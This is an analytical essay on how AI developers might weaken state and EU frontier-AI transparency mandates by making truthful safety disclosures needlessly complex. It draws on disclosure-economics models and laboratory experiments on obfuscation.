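# How AI transparency mandates could be defeated by strategic complexity in disclosures

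## What AI disclosure rules require and who reads the result

A disclosure mandate requires an organisation to publish or hand over specified information. Such rules have applied to lenders and public companies for decades, but to AI developers only recently. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest AI models to publish how they handle the risk of a catastrophe and what their own assessments of each new model found. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules.

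An AI transparency mandate works mainly through readers who find the information, understand it and act differently as a result. A developer with a weakness to hide has reasons to make that difficult. Lying is risky, and omissions are fairly easy to spot. The developer can avoid both problems through strategic complexity, which means making a truthful disclosure harder to understand than necessary because confusion benefits the discloser. The opportunity to do this depends on how the rules are worded and who reads the disclosures.

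### The documents

Developers were writing most of these documents before any law required them. The oldest type is the model card, which describes one AI model's intended uses, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019. One of their examples is a one-page card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. In it, they report error rates by age and sex and warn against using the program to judge emotion.

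A system card, which the developer publishes with a model's release, is usually longer and covers the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, was about sixty pages long, and many of those pages described what outside experts had got early versions of the model to do.

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published, company-wide account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from its most capable models. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, sets out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards the company promises at each level. Such frameworks spread through voluntary commitments, especially those AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of frontier AI rules, counts twenty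 signatories to the Seoul commitments.

The other two types come from the law. In American state laws, a "transparency report" is what a developer must publish when it releases a model. For a smaller developer, this could be one web page with a release date, a list of languages and a contact form. An audit report contains an outside party's findings about whether a company did what it should have done. The audits Illinois requires of frontier developers will not begin until 2028, so the nearest existing examples are the bias audits New York City requires for automated hiring tools. The published summaries of those audits compare selection rates by sex and race.

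### Three state laws built on one template

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer" and must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its use of outside assessors, the risks of using its own models internally, and the protection of its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy).

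A new or substantially modified model also needs a transparency report by the day of release. Every frontier developer must provide seven simple items, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and anything else it did under its framework. The developer explains in its own framework when a modification is substantial enough to need a report, so the developer partly controls when a report is required. The required items do not include the amount of computing that went into the model, although that amount determines whether the law applies.

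The clause in SB 53 that matters most for strategic complexity lets a developer comply by publishing the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card." A two-hundred-page system card can therefore serve as the transparency report, with the required summaries anywhere inside it. The clause is meant to spare developers from publishing everything twice and to avoid punishing those who disclose more than the minimum. New York and Illinois have copied it.

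The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's definitions, topics and report items almost word for word, but its framework clause is a little stricter because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. The law takes effect in January 2027. It gives rulemaking authority to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so New York may end up with more exact requirements than the statute now contains.

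Illinois was the third state to pass such a law. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, which notes that no other American jurisdiction requires AI developers to submit their safety practices to an independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year who has no financial interest in the company. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must report on whether the company has substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. Within thirty days, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state's agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires summaries of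 risk assessments in a machine-readable format.

### The European rules

Most of the information the EU's AI Act requires goes to an authority and never reaches the public. CSIS describes two tiers of requirements. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have technical documentation and a copyright policy. Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or of smaller models that the European AI Office singles out, must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report incidents and keep it secure. The Act states these requirements broadly, and a Code of Practice that companies may choose to sign gives the details.

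Signatories send the AI Office a full safety framework and a report on each of their riskiest models. They have to publish summarised versions only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. The public is unconditionally entitled to a summary of the training data, for which the Commission has issued a template. Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they cannot find suitable experts.

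The lower European threshold covers more models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between the two thresholds. Those figures are based on outside estimates and probably miss models whose developers don't disclose how many operations they used.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | EU (AI Act and Code) |
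|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Public documents | Framework, transparency report | Framework, transparency report | Framework, transparency report, audit summary, redacted audit report | Training-data summary; sometimes a short framework and model report |
| For authorities only | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | Technical documentation on request; full framework and model report; incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
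| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Control over form | List of topics | List of topics, "in detail" for frameworks | List of topics; machine-readable summaries | Templates for some documents |

### What the rules keep back and what they leave open

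All three states let a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the full text for five years. European signatories may also remove commercially sensitive material, or details that would weaken a safeguard if published.

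Much of what developers report never becomes public. Large developers in the three states send the authorities a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Both these summaries and reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from public-records requests. The public will see anonymised totals of the incidents, starting in California in January 2027.

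The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue just above $500 million risks at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for one violation in California, while the European ceiling for the same company would be at least €15 million. Only the attorney general can sue to recover these state penalties, although California employees can sue if their company punishes them for reporting a danger. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the penalty clauses in all three states cover only large developers.

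The opening findings of the Californian and New York laws call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective" disclosure, but the operative clauses standardise little. They list topics but set no order, length, unit of measurement or common tests, and they leave "summary" undefined. Developers must publish "clearly and conspicuously". A regulator might try to apply "clearly" to the writing itself, but the phrase reads more naturally as a rule about where the document sits on a website. The Illinois requirement for machine-readable summaries is only a small step towards a fixed form, because the Act does not define "machine-readable", and two companies could each publish a data file without a single field in common.

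There is a decent argument for this looseness. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A form designed for the models of 2023 would probably cover the wrong things by now. California also has not settled how detailed frameworks should be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, lists this among the choices the state faces at the start of implementation.

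### Four kinds of reader

The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation because the state requires disclosure and then leaves the public to judge on a "buyer beware" basis. But the public includes people with very different questions.

Someone choosing a chatbot wants to know whether to trust it with a medical question or let a child use it. As a voter, the same person may want to know whether AI companies need stricter laws. Members of the public don't have time to read a long technical document for either decision, but they can use one or two plain facts, preferably provided when they are deciding.

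A hospital or bank that builds a service on another company's model has more patience and more at stake. Such firms read these disclosures but do not have to write them, because the New York law does not cover companies that only use, license or build on others' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. In *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, Falcon Rappaport & Berkman expects the law to affect them indirectly, through the checks that businesses run on their suppliers. A firm needs comparable figures to choose between two models, and it needs to know what got worse in a new version to decide whether to accept the upgrade.

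Specialists and journalists read disclosures on behalf of everyone else. They can cope with length, but they need to know the test methods, including how many attempts a test allowed, which version of the model the developer tested, and what counted as a failure. Without those details, they cannot check a claim or explain it to other people.

Regulators need statements and promises specific enough to be shown false or broken, because they must decide whether to ask questions, open an investigation or go to court. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 trusts companies to disclose and empowers government bodies to verify. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law contains no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves enforcement to media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The wording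 of the statute seems to support the critics. California receives incident reports and confidential summaries, and it protects employees who speak up, but SB 53 gives no official a routine power to inspect a developer's tests. If that is right, the Californian regulator depends heavily on the specialists and journalists, so anything that confuses them also helps protect the developer from enforcement.

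### Four ways to leave a reader uninformed

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model will help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The old model gave usable help in 3% of attempts, and the new one gives it in 9%. This is a safety regression, meaning that the new model does worse on a safety test than the previous model did, and the developer would prefer that it get little attention.

Suppose a developer's old model helped with 3% of the requests in a biology test, and its new model helped with 9%. The developer could report 3% for the new model, which is falsehood. It could leave the test out, which is omission. It could write that the model "shows strong safety performance in biology", which is vagueness, because the wording fits so many possible results that it tells the reader little. Or it could use complexity, publishing both results in a form that makes them hard to compare.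 For example, an appendix could give the share of requests the old model helped with (3%), while a table a hundred pages earlier gives the share the new model did not help with (91%).

The state laws prohibit frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. They also prohibit large frontier developers from making such statements about compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. The ban does not cover other subjects, such as how often a model gives wrong medical advice, where only ordinary consumer-protection law applies.

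A developer breaks the law by omitting an item only if that item is on the list of required disclosures. It must include the pathogen result in its transparency report if it ran the test under its framework. If it ran the test for some other reason, the list does not clearly cover the result. Even a listed result only has to be summarized, and any summary leaves out some details.

The only wording in the rules that addresses vagueness is New York's "in detail" requirement, which applies to frameworks but not to reports on individual models. Large developers can also be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to be vague, since each precise promise adds to their legal exposure.

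The state laws do not forbid complexity, and the clause about larger documents leaves room for it. The word "misleading" is probably the best legal basis for challenging it. American courts have held in securities cases that a company can mislead shareholders with true facts if it buries them in a long document or scatters them so that a reasonable reader would miss their combined meaning. A court could read SB 53 the same way, but it is uncertain whether one would. A developer could answer that it gave both numbers, defined both measures and acted in good faith.

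A developer defeats a disclosure mandate when every statement it publishes is true and it has complied with the rule, but the reader's beliefs and choices are no better than they would have been without the document. In the pathogen case, a bank's compliance officer skims the card, sees "91%" and approves the upgrade, as she would have done without the card. The definition does not mention intent, because a well-meaning engineer could produce the same two numbers by accident and the officer would learn no more from them. Whether a mandate is defeated also depends on the reader. A biosecurity researcher with a few hours to spare may well find both figures and subtract, so the mandate works for her even though it fails for the bank. The bank then benefits only if she publishes what she found and somebody there reads it.

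## Why a sender who must tell the truth may choose to be complex

The compliance officer who approved the upgrade after seeing "91%" could have asked why the old and new biology results were so hard to compare, and assumed that the comparison was unflattering. If every reader did this, developers would gain nothing by burying a result, and lawmakers could rely on the market to make disclosures clear. Since the late 1970s, economists have studied a closely related problem, in which sellers may stay silent about quality but cannot lie about it. In their basic model, sellers never gain by hiding information. In laboratory experiments they often do, partly because some readers are too trusting, but also for reasons that would remain even if every reader were perfectly sensible.

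### Unraveling, with scores from 1 to 10

Suppose each developer has a safety score from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), with all ten scores equally common. A developer knows its own score and can't lie about it, but it can publish the score either plainly or in a form so complex that readers learn nothing from it. Readers then guess the score, and each developer wants that guess to be as high as possible.

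If every report is unclear, readers can only guess the average of all ten scores, which is 5.5. Developers with a 6 or higher therefore do better by publishing plainly. Once those five have done so, an unclear report can only come from a developer with a score between 1 and 5, so readers lower their guess to 3. The developers with a 4 and a 5 then prefer to publish plainly too. The average of the remaining scores is 2, so the developer with a 3 does the same. The guess drops to 1.5, and the developer with a 2 publishes plainly as well. Only the developer with a 1 still has an unclear report, and readers can infer its score.

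The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, known as unraveling, in 1981. Readers assume the worst of any sender who does not disclose clearly, so all but the worst senders do. Grossman and Milgrom were writing about senders who stay silent, but the argument also applies to a report that nobody can decode, because readers learn nothing from either. If unraveling worked in practice, a disclosure mandate would hardly need to regulate clarity.

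Unraveling depends on several conditions. One, given in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), is that the sender must be able to prove any true claim. Farina and Leccese (2025) note in *Hiding a Flaw?* that unraveling can also fail when disclosure is costly, or when readers are unsure whether the sender has the information.

Readers must also respond to small differences, and many cannot. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) gives the examples of consumers choosing among a few products and policymakers choosing among a few options. A bank that can only approve or reject a model is similar. Suppose it approves any model with an expected score of at least 5. If every report is unclear, the expected score is 5.5, so the bank approves them all. The developer with a 10 already has the sale and gains nothing by writing clearly. The chain of disclosures therefore never starts,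 and the bank approves the 1s along with the 10s even though it reasons correctly. It could prevent this by announcing that it will reject any model whose report it can't follow.

### When some readers are naive

A naive reader does not treat complexity or silence as a sign of bad news. Suppose 40% of readers are naive and guess 5.5 whenever a report is unclear, while the other 60% correctly work out the average of the hidden scores. As before, developers with 6 or more publish first. The hidden scores then average 3, so the average guess across all readers is 0.4 × 5.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 4. The developer with a 5 publishes, and the one with a 4 is indifferent. With 1 to 4 hidden, the average guess is 3.7, so the developer with a 4 publishes too. With 1 to 3 hidden, it is 0.4 × 5.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.4. The developer with a 3 is better off hidden, so no one else publishes.

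For any naive share n, if the scores from 1 to k are hidden, their average is (k + 1)/2 and the average guess is

5.5n + (1 − n)(k + 1)/2.

The developer with score k stays hidden as long as this is at least k. Doubling both sides gives 11n + (1 − n)(k + 1) ≥ 2k, and collecting the terms in k gives

k ≤ (1 + 10n)/(1 + n).

With n = 0.4 the right-hand side is about 3.6, so three scores hide.

| Naive share of readers | Scores that hide | Average guess at an unclear report |
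|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.45 |
| 20% | 1 and 2 | 2.3 |
| 40% | 1 to 3 | 3.4 |
| 60% | 1 to 4 | 4.3 |
| 100% | 1 to 5 | 5.5 |

Even if every reader is naive, the top half of developers publish plainly, so in this model complexity only helps developers with something below average to hide. It also hurts sceptical readers. When 40% of readers are naive, the sceptical ones guess 2 for every unclear report, which is right on average, but they can't tell a 1 from a 3. That distinction may be the one that matters to a regulator deciding whether to open an investigation.

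Readers' expectations can determine the outcome. If 20% of readers are naive and the sceptical rest assume that every unclear report comes from a developer with a 1, the average guess falls to 1.9. A developer with a 2 then does better by publishing clearly, which makes the sceptical readers' assumption correct.

### An experiment in truthful complexity

Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, studied this situation with a laboratory game. They recruited 294 people aged 25 or younger for sessions of thirty rounds at Harvard Business School. In each round, a computer paired people at random and made one the sender and the other the reader. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 10 and chose a report length from 1 to 20. The computer then filled the report with that many random whole numbers between −10 and 10, which always added up to the secret number, so the sender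 could neither lie nor omit it. A sender with a 3 could show the reader "3", or choose a length of four and have the reader see something like 8, −6, 5, −4.

The reader had sixty seconds to guess the secret number, without paper or a calculator. An exact guess earned the reader 110 units (150 units were worth a dollar), a miss by one earned 102, a miss by three earned 75, and a miss by nine lost the reader 54. The sender's pay depended only on the guess and rose from −54 for a guess of 1 to 110 for a guess of 10. After each round, both players learned the secret number, the report length, the guess and their own pay.

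If unraveling had worked, everyone with a 2 or more would have sent a short report.

| Secret number | Senders choosing 15–20 numbers | Senders choosing 1–5 numbers | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 14% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 72% | 11% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 62% | 19% | 3.4 |
| 4 | 49% | 27% | 4.2 |
| 5 | 39% | 34% | 5.2 |
| 6 | 25% | 45% | 6.0 |
| 7 | 20% | 58% | 6.9 |
| 8 | 14% | 71% | 7.7 |
| 9 | 13% | 73% | 8.6 |
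| 10 | 9% | 80% | 9.6 |

Senders with bad numbers mostly hid them in complex reports and earned more by doing so. Measured from the lowest possible payoff, senders with a 2 earned about 71% more than they would have under full unraveling, while senders with a 10 earned about 4% less. Readers' guesses were off by an average of 0.24 when the report was a single number and 1.28 when it was twenty numbers. With twenty numbers, their guesses were too high by an average of 0.66.

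The median guess was correct for all ten secret numbers, so senders profited from a minority of guesses that were far off. Some of these were random guesses that the computer entered when readers ran out of time, which happened with about one in ten of the twenty-number reports. Without those cases, the average overestimate for those reports falls to 0.48. Complexity of this kind weakened the disclosure, but readers still learned a good deal from long reports. Someone who ignored the contents and always guessed 3, the best single guess for reports of fifteen numbers or more, would have missed by about 1.9 on average, while actual readers missed by 1.1.

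Some senders gave bad news plainly, against their own interest. Senders with numbers from 1 to 3 chose a short report 16% of the time, as often in the second half of the session as in the first. Jin and colleagues found some signs that a sense of fairness motivated them. People who reported low numbers simply were also somewhat more likely, when they were readers, to guess one too high after a sender had been straightforward, which rewarded the sender.

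### Why the guesses were too high

Most readers knew what a long report meant, so naivety does not seem to be the main reason they guessed too high. After the last round, the experimenters asked everyone to estimate the average secret number behind reports of sixteen to twenty numbers. The average estimate was 2.5, below the true average of 3.6, so people were, if anything, too cynical. Only 12.6% gave an estimate above the truth, which is how Jin and colleagues defined naivety. Yet the same people's guesses during the game, for the same reports, averaged 4.2.

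A naive share of 12.6% also can't explain the senders' choices. With that share, the formula above gives a limit of 2.007, so only senders with a score of 1 or 2 would hide it, and those with a 2 would gain almost nothing by doing so. But in the experiment, senders with a 3 chose long reports 62% of the time.

Jin and colleagues therefore looked at how well people judged their own arithmetic. They gave 160 of the subjects a paid test of four sums, each with twenty numbers. A third of them got all four right. When asked how many they had got right, 33.8% overestimated, by about one and a half questions.

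Overconfidence can mislead even a reader who knows that long reports usually carry bad news. Suppose she adds up a long report in a hurry and gets 7. In the experiment, the true number was 7 in only about 5% of long reports and 3 or less in more than half, so she may well have made an adding mistake, and a careful reader would lower her guess. A reader who is sure of her sum doesn't, because she believes this report is an exception.

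To separate the two causes, Jin and colleagues built a statistical model of a reader who sees a long report, adds it up with some error, weighs the result against what long reports usually contain, and guesses. They took the rate of adding errors from the arithmetic test. To represent naivety, they had 12.6% of readers believe that a long report was equally likely to hide any number. To represent overconfidence, they had readers believe that 72.5% of readers were good adders, when the actual share was 63.8%. The table gives the average error for long reports, with a plus sign where the guess was too high.

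| | Secret number 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual readers | +0.77 | +0.10 | −0.89 |
| Model with neither bias | +0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
| With naivety | +0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 |
| With overconfidence | +0.75 | +0.02 | −0.90 |
| With both | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.89 |

Overconfidence improves the fit much more than naivety does. Jin and colleagues emphasise the middle column, where only the versions with overconfidence produce guesses that are too high. But the left-hand column may matter more for disclosure law. The worst senders got nearly all of their benefit even in the version of the model where readers had no bias. Readers who misjudge a 1 can only guess too high, so any noise helps a sender with a 1. Teaching readers to be suspicious or humble would therefore barely reduce this benefit.

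The estimate describes only a single representative reader, and the experimenters measured overconfidence without varying it, so something correlated with overconfidence could be the cause instead. As a direct check, they had seventy people do another set of sums after telling them exactly how common each answer was, using the odds from the long reports in their own session. When the answer was 1, people still guessed too high, by 0.95 on average compared with 1.33 in the game. The group was too small to show whether knowing the odds had helped a little or not at all.

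### Practice helps against silence more than against complexity

Thirty rounds of immediate, complete feedback did not stop the obfuscation in *Complex Disclosure*. Senders with a 10 cut their average report from 5.8 numbers in the first ten rounds to 2.5 in the last ten, while senders with a 1 lengthened theirs from 14.5 to 16. Readers' average error on long reports fell only from 1.27 to 1.00, and readers in separate sessions without feedback did about as well.

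Silence works differently from complexity. In a companion experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders could either show their number or withhold it. They withheld bad numbers, and many readers were not sceptical enough when a number was missing. But when readers saw the true number after every round, behaviour moved towards unraveling.

One explanation is that readers learn more easily from silence than from complexity. A blank report leaves nothing to interpret, so after a few rounds a reader learns that blanks mean low numbers. A long report requires her to work out the number, and because she gets it right most of the time, she has reason to trust herself next time. Jin and colleagues similarly suggest that overconfident people may give weight to their successes and discount their failures.

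Real disclosures cover many facts at once, so a document can report some results clearly and omit others. Farina and Leccese tested whether this contrast makes readers suspicious, using a game in which senders had either one or two numbers from 1 to 5 to disclose. Senders with two numbers disclosed the bad ones (1 and 2) 33.4% of the time, compared with 16.5% for senders with one, because they expected readers to be suspicious of a gap next to a disclosed number. But readers weren't suspicious. In both versions, they guessed close to 3, the average of the range, whenever a number was missing. If readers of a system card behave the same way, a developer can report its coding results well and its biology results badly without the contrast making readers suspicious. The experiment is still partly reassuring, since expecting suspicion was enough to make senders more open.

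A mandate thus replaces silence, which people can learn to see through, with complexity, which they learn about slowly. Where readers get quick and reliable feedback, this may even leave them worse off. Readers of AI disclosures seldom get such feedback, so they would probably stay naive about silence too, and a muddled disclosure is better for them than none.

### Obfuscation with rational readers

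In a 2020 working paper, *Communication, Perception, and Strategic Obfuscation*, the economists Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen showed that obfuscation can survive even when readers draw every correct inference. As Jin and colleagues describe the model, a sender who tries to be clear succeeds only with a certain probability, and readers have to spend effort to decode an obscure message. Together these frictions can stop unraveling completely, because an obscure message no longer proves that the sender meant to hide something.

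The ten scores show the effect in a simplified form. Suppose every reader is rational, decoding an unclear report takes more effort than it is worth, and 20% of the developers who try to write clearly fail. There is one developer with each score, and those with 1, 2 and 3 hide on purpose, which produces three unclear reports. The other seven, whose scores average 7, produce 1.4 more by accident on average. The scores behind the unclear reports sum to 6 + 9.8 = 15.8, and dividing by 4.4 gives 3.6, which is what rational readers guess when they see an unclear report. That is above 3 and below 4, so exactly those three developers gain from hiding. The result is almost the same as with 40% naive readers, even though no reader here is naive.

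However, this harms developers whose disclosures are complex by accident. A developer with an 8 whose engineers wrote a muddled card also gets a guess of 3.6. Training readers to be more suspicious would only make their guesses worse. Unraveling would resume if honest developers wrote more clearly, because readers could no longer mistake deliberate complexity for an accident.

De Clippel and Rozen also ran an experiment, in which senders could make readers count red and blue balls in a display to find the answer. Most senders obfuscated, as they did in *Complex Disclosure*. According to Jin and colleagues, the difference is that obfuscation was the equilibrium response in De Clippel and Rozen's game and was worthwhile even without mistaken readers.

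*Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. A firm sets how much time and effort a buyer needs to learn about a product. It does this before it knows whether the product is any good for her, so she can infer nothing from the difficulty. She then decides how much learning is worth the effort. If she would buy on her initial impression, the firm does best to make learning as hard as possible, because new information could only lose the sale.

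If the buyer's first impression is unfavourable, a moderate amount of difficulty may work best for the firm. In one of Linhares and Monte's examples, the product has a 25% chance of being good, and the buyer gains 2 from buying a good one and loses 1 from buying a bad one. Without any information she won't buy, and with perfect information she buys 25% of the time. At the firm's preferred level of difficulty she buys about 28% of the time, because she settles for rough information that leans towards buying. Her expected gain, after subtracting the effort of learning, falls from 0.50 with perfect information to 0.16. But if she would lose 2 from a bad product instead of 1, she becomes too cautious for this to work, and the firm chooses full transparency. The larger potential loss therefore leaves her better off. So generous refunds or indemnities for business customers, which reduce that loss,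 could in some cases weaken a developer's reasons to be clear.

Linhares and Monte observe that a disclosure mandate does not solve the problem, because the firm can add as much pointless material as it likes to the required document. The American state laws permit this too, because they allow a transparency report to be part of a larger document.

### From the laboratory to AI developers

The readers in the *Complex Disclosure* experiment were young and had a minute and no calculator, whereas a specialist at a research institute has days and a computer. A spreadsheet would have solved the experimental task at once, so the size of the readers' errors doesn't show how badly an expert would misread a system card. The finding about confidence may apply better to experts. Jin and colleagues cite psychological research in which people overrate their performance more as a task gets harder, and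 suggest that overconfidence might therefore matter more outside the laboratory. A biologist who is justifiably confident when reading the pathogen chapter may read the cybersecurity chapter just as confidently. Expert readers also don't always remove the sender's incentive to complicate. Aghamolla and Smith, in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, argue that financial markets may respond better to complex reports than to simple ones, and in a model by Perez-Richet and Prady, even good firms complicate what they send to a certifier.

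The readers in these games also had to guess, whereas a bank can choose another supplier. Fehr and Wu (2025), in *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets*, found that buyers in experimental markets dislike needlessly complex products, which makes that kind of obfuscation fragile. This is the best evidence that ordinary commercial pressure could help, but such pressure only helps where an equally good model with a clearer card exists, and a regulator or a voter can't switch to another supplier.

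Jin and colleagues kept the players anonymous and reshuffled them every round so that reputation would not affect their choices. AI developers publish under their own names and release models every few months, so a journalist who catches one burying a bad result can warn readers about its next card. But the journalist can only do this if the true result is revealed, as it was in the experiment, where the computer announced it after every round. The rate at which a model helps with pathogen requests may never become public in any other form, and a reader who never learns that she was misled cannot hold it against the developer.

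A good reputation can also make obfuscation more attractive. In Linhares and Monte's model, the firm wants to keep a buyer from learning more when that buyer is already inclined to buy. A developer that has earned the bank's trust faces such a buyer each time it offers an upgrade.

When readers learn from repeated dealings with a firm, the firm can respond by obfuscating again. Carlin and Manso, in *Obfuscation Learning and the Evolution of Investor Sophistication*, model financial firms that choose when to obfuscate while investors gradually become better informed. They show that programmes to educate investors may lead firms to obfuscate more, leaving everyone worse off. An AI developer could do something similar by reorganising its system card or changing its measures once readers are used to the old ones. Carlin and Manso also find that competition reduces obfuscation, so a crowded market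 for AI models should have less of it than one with two or three suppliers.

The laboratory game differs most from AI in assuming that the sender always knows the secret number. A developer doesn't know how its model will behave with millions of users, and it chooses which tests to run. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) analyses a sender who chooses tests in private and cannot prove which ones it chose. A developer is in a similar position under SB 53, which prescribes no common set of tests.

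Unraveling is weak here because a gap in the document may be innocent. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* compares such a gap to a fund manager's short trading record, where investors can't tell whether the fund is new or the manager left out the bad years. The arithmetic is the same as for accidental complexity. If 20% of developers never ran a test, and nobody can tell which ones, developers with scores of 1 to 3 can withhold their results and look the same, and a rational reader who sees no result guesses a score of 3.6.

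Rules about evidence can also affect what a sender chooses to learn. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) studies a sender who starts out knowing no more than the reader and can investigate in private before reporting. Under some rules about what she can prove, she learns everything and reveals all of it. A developer that must publish whatever it finds, but may choose what to look for, could instead skip a test whose result it fears. The bank's officer could not infer that result from the card, however suspicious she was, because nobody would have run the test.

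## How to tell deliberate complexity from necessary detail

A developer that publishes a confusing system card can reasonably say that its product is complicated and that a shorter card would leave out details that specialists need. This defence also matters legally, because the state laws exempt statements made in good faith. A regulator challenging the card therefore needs evidence that the developer made it harder to read than necessary.

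In the biology test, the new model helped with 9% of requests, but a biosecurity specialist can't do much with that figure alone. She needs the details of the method, which make the card longer and which most other readers won't follow. A developer that runs sixty tests will also publish a longer card than one that runs six, so a rule against length would reward developers for testing less. Technical vocabulary can also be useful. Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2025) studied the conference calls in which managers discuss results with financial analysts, and found that precise language helps experts exchange information.

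Complexity therefore proves little by itself. Two economic models go further and explain why a sender with good news might choose it.

### Why very good news can also produce a complex report

In *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, Aghamolla and Smith model a manager who must report some news and wants investors to think as well of the company as possible. She can issue one of three kinds of report. Everyone can follow a simple report, but it omits so much detail that it may fail to convey the news. A complex, informative report always conveys the news to sophisticated investors, but other investors learn nothing from it. An obfuscated report is full of irrelevant detail, and even sophisticated investors may learn nothing from it. Unsophisticated investors can see that a report is complex, but not whether the detail is useful. Sophisticated investors who find nothing in a complex report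 know that it is obfuscated.

For example, take the safety scores from 1 to 10, and suppose half of readers are experts. A simple card has a 30% chance of conveying the score, and if it does, everyone learns it. Only experts can learn the score from a complex card. They always learn it if the card is informative, and 30% of the time if it is obfuscated. Readers who learn nothing guess 5.5, but experts who learn nothing from a complex card guess 4. (They don't guess lower, since some developers write badly by accident.) A developer with a score of 10 that publishes an informative complex card then gets an average guess of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 7.75.

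| Developer's score | Complex and informative | Simple | Obfuscated | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 4.15 | 4.30 | Obfuscated |
| 4 | 4.75 | 5.05 | 4.75 | Simple |
| 10 | 7.75 | 6.85 | 5.65 | Complex and informative |

The developer with a 10 wants as many readers as possible to learn its score, so the detailed card suits it best. The developer with a 1 wants to hide its score from as many as it can. The developer with a 4 would also like to soften the reaction, but it would lose more from experts' suspicion than it would gain from other readers' confusion.

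This example fixes the guesses at 5.5 and 4 to keep the arithmetic short. In the full model, readers adjust their guesses to what managers do, and Aghamolla and Smith prove that in every equilibrium managers issue complex reports for the best and worst news and simple ones in between. In the equilibrium that always exists, managers use simple reports only for moderately bad news, so the share price falls on average after a simple report and rises after a complex one.

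This result holds only if the audience includes enough experts. If it includes few, or if simplifying loses little information, good news comes in simple reports and the worst news in obfuscated ones. Complexity is therefore more suspicious in a notice to consumers than in a chapter for biosecurity specialists.

In the cases that Aghamolla and Smith calculated from their model, managers used simple reports less often when those reports conveyed more, partly because managers with bad news then preferred to obfuscate. If AI developers behave the same way, fewer of them may use an optional summary when a regulator makes it more informative.

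Aghamolla and Smith looked for the pattern in 203,749 quarterly reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2019. They measured how good or bad the news was by how far the share price moved, relative to the market, in the three days around the announcement of results. Reports were most complex when the news was very good or very bad, and this pattern was stronger at companies where institutions such as pension funds owned a larger share.

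Complicated events might cause both extreme news and complex reports. To check this, Aghamolla and Smith used a method from *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* (Bushee, Gow and Taylor, 2018). They controlled for the complexity of analysts' language on the company's conference call, since analysts have little reason to obfuscate. The U-shape remained, but it is shallow. One of their measures, the Fog index, estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs. In their main estimates, the score is about 0.12 years higher when the share price falls 20% than when it doesn't change, and about 0.09 years higher when it rises 20%.

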